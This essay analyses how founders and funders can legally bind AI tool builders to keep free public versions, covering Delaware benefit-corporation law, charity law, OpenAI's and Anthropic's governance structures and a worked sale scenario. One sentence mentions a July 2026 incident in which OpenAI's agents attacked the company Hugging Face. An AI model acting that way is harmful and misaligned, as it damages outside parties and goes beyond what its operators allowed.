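Investors, large customers and model providers can push a tool builder to neglect people who don't pay. Founders and donors can resist this pressure by writing rules into a charter, contract or licence in advance. A rule works only if somebody has the right to enforce it, a reason to do so, and a remedy that changes the outcome.

### What Delaware's PBC law requires

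Most American start-ups with venture funding incorporate in Delaware, which created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the company's charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed decision, without a conflict of interest, that at least some people of sound judgement would approve.

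Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares. That was $2 million worth of shares in Elicit at its Series A, when the company was worth $100 million. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough even if they amount to less than 2 percent. This greatly lowers the threshold at Anthropic, a PBC. It was worth about $1.1 trillion at the price of its November 2026 share offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so 2 percent of its shares would have cost $22 billion.

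The people a PBC is supposed to benefit have no such right. A student who loses a free research tool can't sue under this law, because the directors owe students no duty.

Shareholders who sue can ask a court to block a decision, but they will rarely get money from the directors. Delaware companies can exempt directors from paying damages for most mistakes, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Failing to balance competing interests counts as neither, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

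A PBC must also send shareholders a statement at least every two years that lists its public benefit goals, how it measures progress toward them, the facts on that progress, and its own assessment of it. The board chooses the goals and the measures, so a tool builder could report how many people have ever registered and leave out how much free users can still do. Delaware doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, although a charter can require both.

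Shareholders can also drop the status. Justia's *2019 Delaware Code* (2019) shows that a company once needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting shares to become a PBC, and a similar vote to stop being one. Delaware has since removed these special votes, so the board and a simple majority of the voting shares can normally remove the public benefit from the charter. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the form still has if shareholders can abandon it so easily. Founders can partly address this objection by writing a higher voting threshold into the charter.

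The law therefore protects directors who favour the mission but seldom forces other directors to favour it. Suppose a free version costs a company $2 million a year. One board keeps it because the charter promises public access to evidence. Another closes it, gives licences to a few schools and invests the savings in a product for drug companies. If both boards studied the question and had no conflicts of interest, a court would probably uphold both decisions. *A Strong First Step* (2026) expects boards that take the balancing duty seriously to consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. But shareholders can elect directors who take the duty less seriously.

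Courts have had few chances to clarify the duty. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) names the lack of case law as one of the main obstacles to wider use of the form. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

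### Why investors accept the form

Dorff and colleagues found 295 Delaware PBCs that raised a total of more than $2.5 billion in early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. Much of the money came from ordinary, profit-seeking venture firms. These firms invested slightly less per round in PBCs than in conventional companies and favoured businesses that sell to consumers, which made the researchers wonder whether some companies used PBC status to improve their image. The researchers concluded that PBC status was probably secondary in investors' decisions.

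*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) uses records of every Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) formed by the end of 2024. Within three years of founding, 11.2 percent of PBC start-ups had raised venture capital, compared with 5.6 percent of Delaware start-ups in general. Among companies that both raised venture capital and converted to a PBC, nearly 80 percent converted after the first investment. Venture investors can usually veto such a change, so they evidently didn't object. In this larger study, PBCs raised about as much per round as other companies, and their investors did at least as well when they sold.

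The researchers attribute much of the difference to investors who care about social goals. Funds with such goals were more likely to back PBCs, and investment in local PBCs fell in states that stopped public pension funds from considering those goals.

Founders thus have little reason to fear that PBC status will deter investors. But if the status rarely prevents a large exit, investors who need one have little reason to avoid it. Chen and Mezzanotti acknowledge that nothing guarantees a PBC will operate differently from a standard company, and evidence about investment can't show whether the public got more from these companies.

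### What charity law adds in a spin-out

Charity law is stricter, because a nonprofit's property must keep serving its charitable purpose. A nonprofit that transfers software to a company should get fair value for it, and directors with no stake in the buyer should approve the deal. Ought said it had met both conditions when it sold Elicit's software. Under federal tax law, insiders who pay less than fair value must repay the difference and pay a tax of 25 percent of it, which rises to 200 percent if they don't correct the transaction in time.

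The state attorney general is the main enforcer and can ask a court to block or undo a transfer, recover money, or remove directors. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. The office spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's case and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. An organization with ten employees that builds a research tool is unlikely to get that much attention.

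Donors have a harder time enforcing a mission. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later sued, alleging that its leaders had stolen a charity. He asked the court to make OpenAI pay its nonprofit more than $130 billion, remove two leaders and unwind the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Musk said he would appeal (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's gifts came with no commitment that it would remain a nonprofit. A donor who wants a tool to stay free should therefore put that condition in the grant agreement and act quickly if the builder breaks it.

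Getting fair value protects the charity's money, but the new company can still close the free version the next day, even if the nonprofit got an excellent price. Users' protection depends on what else the nonprofit keeps, such as a permanent licence to run the public version or control of the company's board.

A nonprofit that relies on shares alone may lose control of a company. If it starts with 51 percent of a company that has one class of stock, and new investors then buy newly issued shares amounting to 20 percent of the company, its holding falls to 40.8 percent (51 × 0.8) and it can be outvoted. Michael Dorff, one of the researchers who studied PBC funding, told Engadget that a separate class of stock with the right to elect a majority of the board would be more stable (Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*). Issuing new ordinary shares doesn't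 dilute that right. A passive stake such as 10 percent of Elicit could make Ought rich without giving it any say over how much of the product serves drug companies. With a class of stock that elected the board, Ought could replace directors who neglected the mission, even if it owned very little of the company.

### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI is the largest test of nonprofit control. In late 2024, five years after creating its for-profit subsidiary, it proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the subsidiary in exchange for shares. Former employees, charities and Musk objected. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

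The company became a PBC that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of it, while Microsoft got roughly 27 percent, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms:

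- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to sell itself or material assets, change its stated mission, or create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. A foundation committee can halt the release of a model.
- The company must publish a report on its mission every year and give the foundation the technology and staff support it reasonably needs, free of charge.
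- The foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or mission.

The parties take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone. These terms give the foundation vetoes. The attorney general gets advance notice and can go to court, but has no automatic veto over a sale. The foundation's power over directors also lasts only as long as it holds the Class N stock, which its own board can give up.

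That board is the main weakness, because most of its members also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, counts only two of the foundation's 11 directors who don't. The other nine have to judge, on the foundation's behalf, decisions they made for the company. One of the two, Paul Christiano, formerly of Ought's board, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director from outside the company's board.

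Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control of OpenAI "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board did try to exercise its authority once, in November 2023, when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but not enough support to keep him out. A small nonprofit could face the same problem if its company's engineers stood to gain from a sale.

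The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent little on its mission compared with what it owns. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the subsidiary began (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). At the end of 2025, its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, and it had given about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025 percent of those holdings (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). In March 2026, the foundation promised $1 billion in grants over the next year, or 0.6 percent of the holdings.

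OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its 2024 tax form, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* points out. The agreement with California refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the new wording probably doesn't change OpenAI's legal duties, though it may show what its leaders want to emphasise. California has since begun investigating the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so the state is still using its general powers over OpenAI.

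Anthropic gives similar powers to people who don't profit from its shares. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share, which elects four of the company's seven directors. The five trustees can't sell the share or earn anything from it. Their remedy is to replace directors, but Head Topics reports that they can't appoint or remove the fourth of their directors without the consent of a committee the founders will probably control. The seven co-founders also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So the arrangement protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from its founders. Power could later shift to the trust, because the founders' special share expires after a transition period if fewer than three of them remain in the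 group that holds it (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

### Devices for small builders

Regulators took more than a year to negotiate OpenAI's terms. A small nonprofit can write much simpler terms before a spin-out, while it still owns the software and can refuse to transfer it.

If a company closes its free website, an open-source licence like the one for Polis lets users set up their own. But the company can still sell itself, and if it owns all the copyright, it can keep its next version private. Whoever runs the new site must also pay for computing. At the earlier example's price of $4 a run, a volunteer group that offered 10,000 free runs a month would need $40,000 a month.

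A grant agreement can require the builder to offer a free public version, and the funder can withhold payments or demand money back if the builder withdraws it. The agreement should specify how much people can do for free, whether they get the same model as paying customers, and how long the free version must stay available. Edison's offer of free credits to academics had no firm end date. When Edison withdrew the offer, academics had little to rely on beyond a public announcement. A funder with a contract could have objected.

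The builder can instead commit to the free version in its charter, which lasts beyond any one grant. Shareholders can enforce the charter in court, but they can also vote to amend it, so the nonprofit should have a separate vote on any change to that clause. The vote has to cover mergers as well as ordinary amendments, or a buyer could merge the company into another one with a different charter. California's agreement with OpenAI protects the foundation's rights against changes made "by way of merger or otherwise".

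A veto over a sale of the company is the most direct protection. The holder can refuse consent and ask a court to block a deal that goes ahead anyway. The veto should also cover sales and exclusive licences of the software, since a buyer may not need the company itself. If venture investors resist, a founder could offer a narrower veto that applies only if the buyer won't keep the free version.

American tax law also lets a private foundation make a programme-related investment in a company, which is a loan or share purchase made mainly for a charitable purpose and without profit as a significant purpose. The foundation can make free access a condition and require the company to repay the money or buy back the shares if it breaks that condition. Some investors are already used to such terms. Impact Capital Managers and Morrison Foerster's *Legal Innovation in Impact Investing* surveyed venture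 and private equity investors about the legal tools they use to protect a company's social impact.

A cap on returns limits how much investors can take and sends the surplus to the nonprofit. OpenAI's subsidiary capped Microsoft's profits at 100 times its first investment. A cap of 100 on the $22 million in the earlier example would allow $2.2 billion, ten times what the investors hoped to get, so it would hardly affect their decisions. A cap of five would allow $110 million, but the venture capitalists surveyed by Gompers and colleagues wanted 5.5 times their money on average. A cap low enough to matter may therefore drive investors away. Even OpenAI couldn't keep its cap. According to The Conversation, its investors put in $6.6 billion in 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI adopted a structure without a cap.

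### A buyer who wants to close the free version

Suppose a Delaware PBC makes a reasoning tool. Investors put in $22 million and own 45 percent, founders and staff own 35 percent, and the nonprofit that created the tool owns 20 percent. A buyer offers $300 million in cash and plans to close the free public version. Everyone except the nonprofit wants to accept.

| Device | Who can invoke it | What they can do | Effect on the sale |
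| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PBC status | Directors, or holders of 2% of the shares | Directors can refuse; shareholders can sue | Delays it |
| Nonprofit's ordinary shares | The nonprofit | Vote against and lose, 80 to 20 | Nothing, apart from the right to sue |
| Nonprofit's right to elect the board | The nonprofit | Replace directors who favour the sale | Stops it |
| Veto over a sale | Its holder | Refuse consent and go to court | Stops it |
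| Free version in the charter | Shareholders | Sue until the buyer amends the charter | Delays the closure |
| The same clause with a separate vote for the nonprofit | The nonprofit | Refuse the amendment | Stops the closure, and probably the sale |
| Free version in a grant agreement | The funder | Demand repayment | Delays the closure at most |
| Charity law | The attorney general | Review any sale of the nonprofit's own assets | May delay it |
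| Open-source licence | Anyone with the code | Run the last public version | Nothing |
| Licence kept by the nonprofit | The nonprofit | Run a public version itself | Nothing |
| Foundation investment without a veto | The foundation | Get its money back | Nothing |
| Capped returns | The nonprofit | Collect the surplus | Nothing |

PBC status helps most if the directors oppose the sale. When a conventional company's board agrees to a cash sale, Delaware courts generally expect it to seek the best price. A PBC's directors have a much better argument for refusing, or for accepting $250 million from a buyer who would keep the free version. But the other shareholders have 80 percent of the votes and can elect new directors. The nonprofit holds enough shares to sue, though it would probably lose if the new board had studied the offer and had no conflict of interest.

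Repaying a $1 million grant would cost a third of 1 percent of the purchase price, so the buyer could treat it as a small fee. Capping investors' returns at five times their investment would reduce their proceeds from $135 million to $110 million and give the nonprofit another $25 million, but the public would still lose the tool.

The licences don't affect the sale, but they could allow a public version to continue. The nonprofit would receive $60 million for its shares and could spend some of that on running a free service if it had a licence to the software, though it would need its own engineers to keep up with new models. Otherwise, it would have to build a new tool or spend the money on something else.

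Even a veto protects the mission only if its holder is willing and able to use it. The nonprofit's directors might decide that $60 million would do more for the public than the free version does, and they might be right. Harvard and MIT made a similar choice when they sold edX. A second organisation that held the veto but no shares would be harder to tempt, but it would need enough money to defend its refusal in court.

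A promise from the buyer is weaker still. The former shareholders could put it in the sale contract, but once they are paid, they have little reason to sue if the buyer breaks it. The nonprofit should be a party to the contract, with the right to get the code and a licence if the buyer closes the free version.

A builder can also shut out free users without selling anything. Edison had the same owners when it cut academics' credits, so a veto over a sale would not have applied. Only a rule about the free version, with someone entitled to enforce it, covers that decision.
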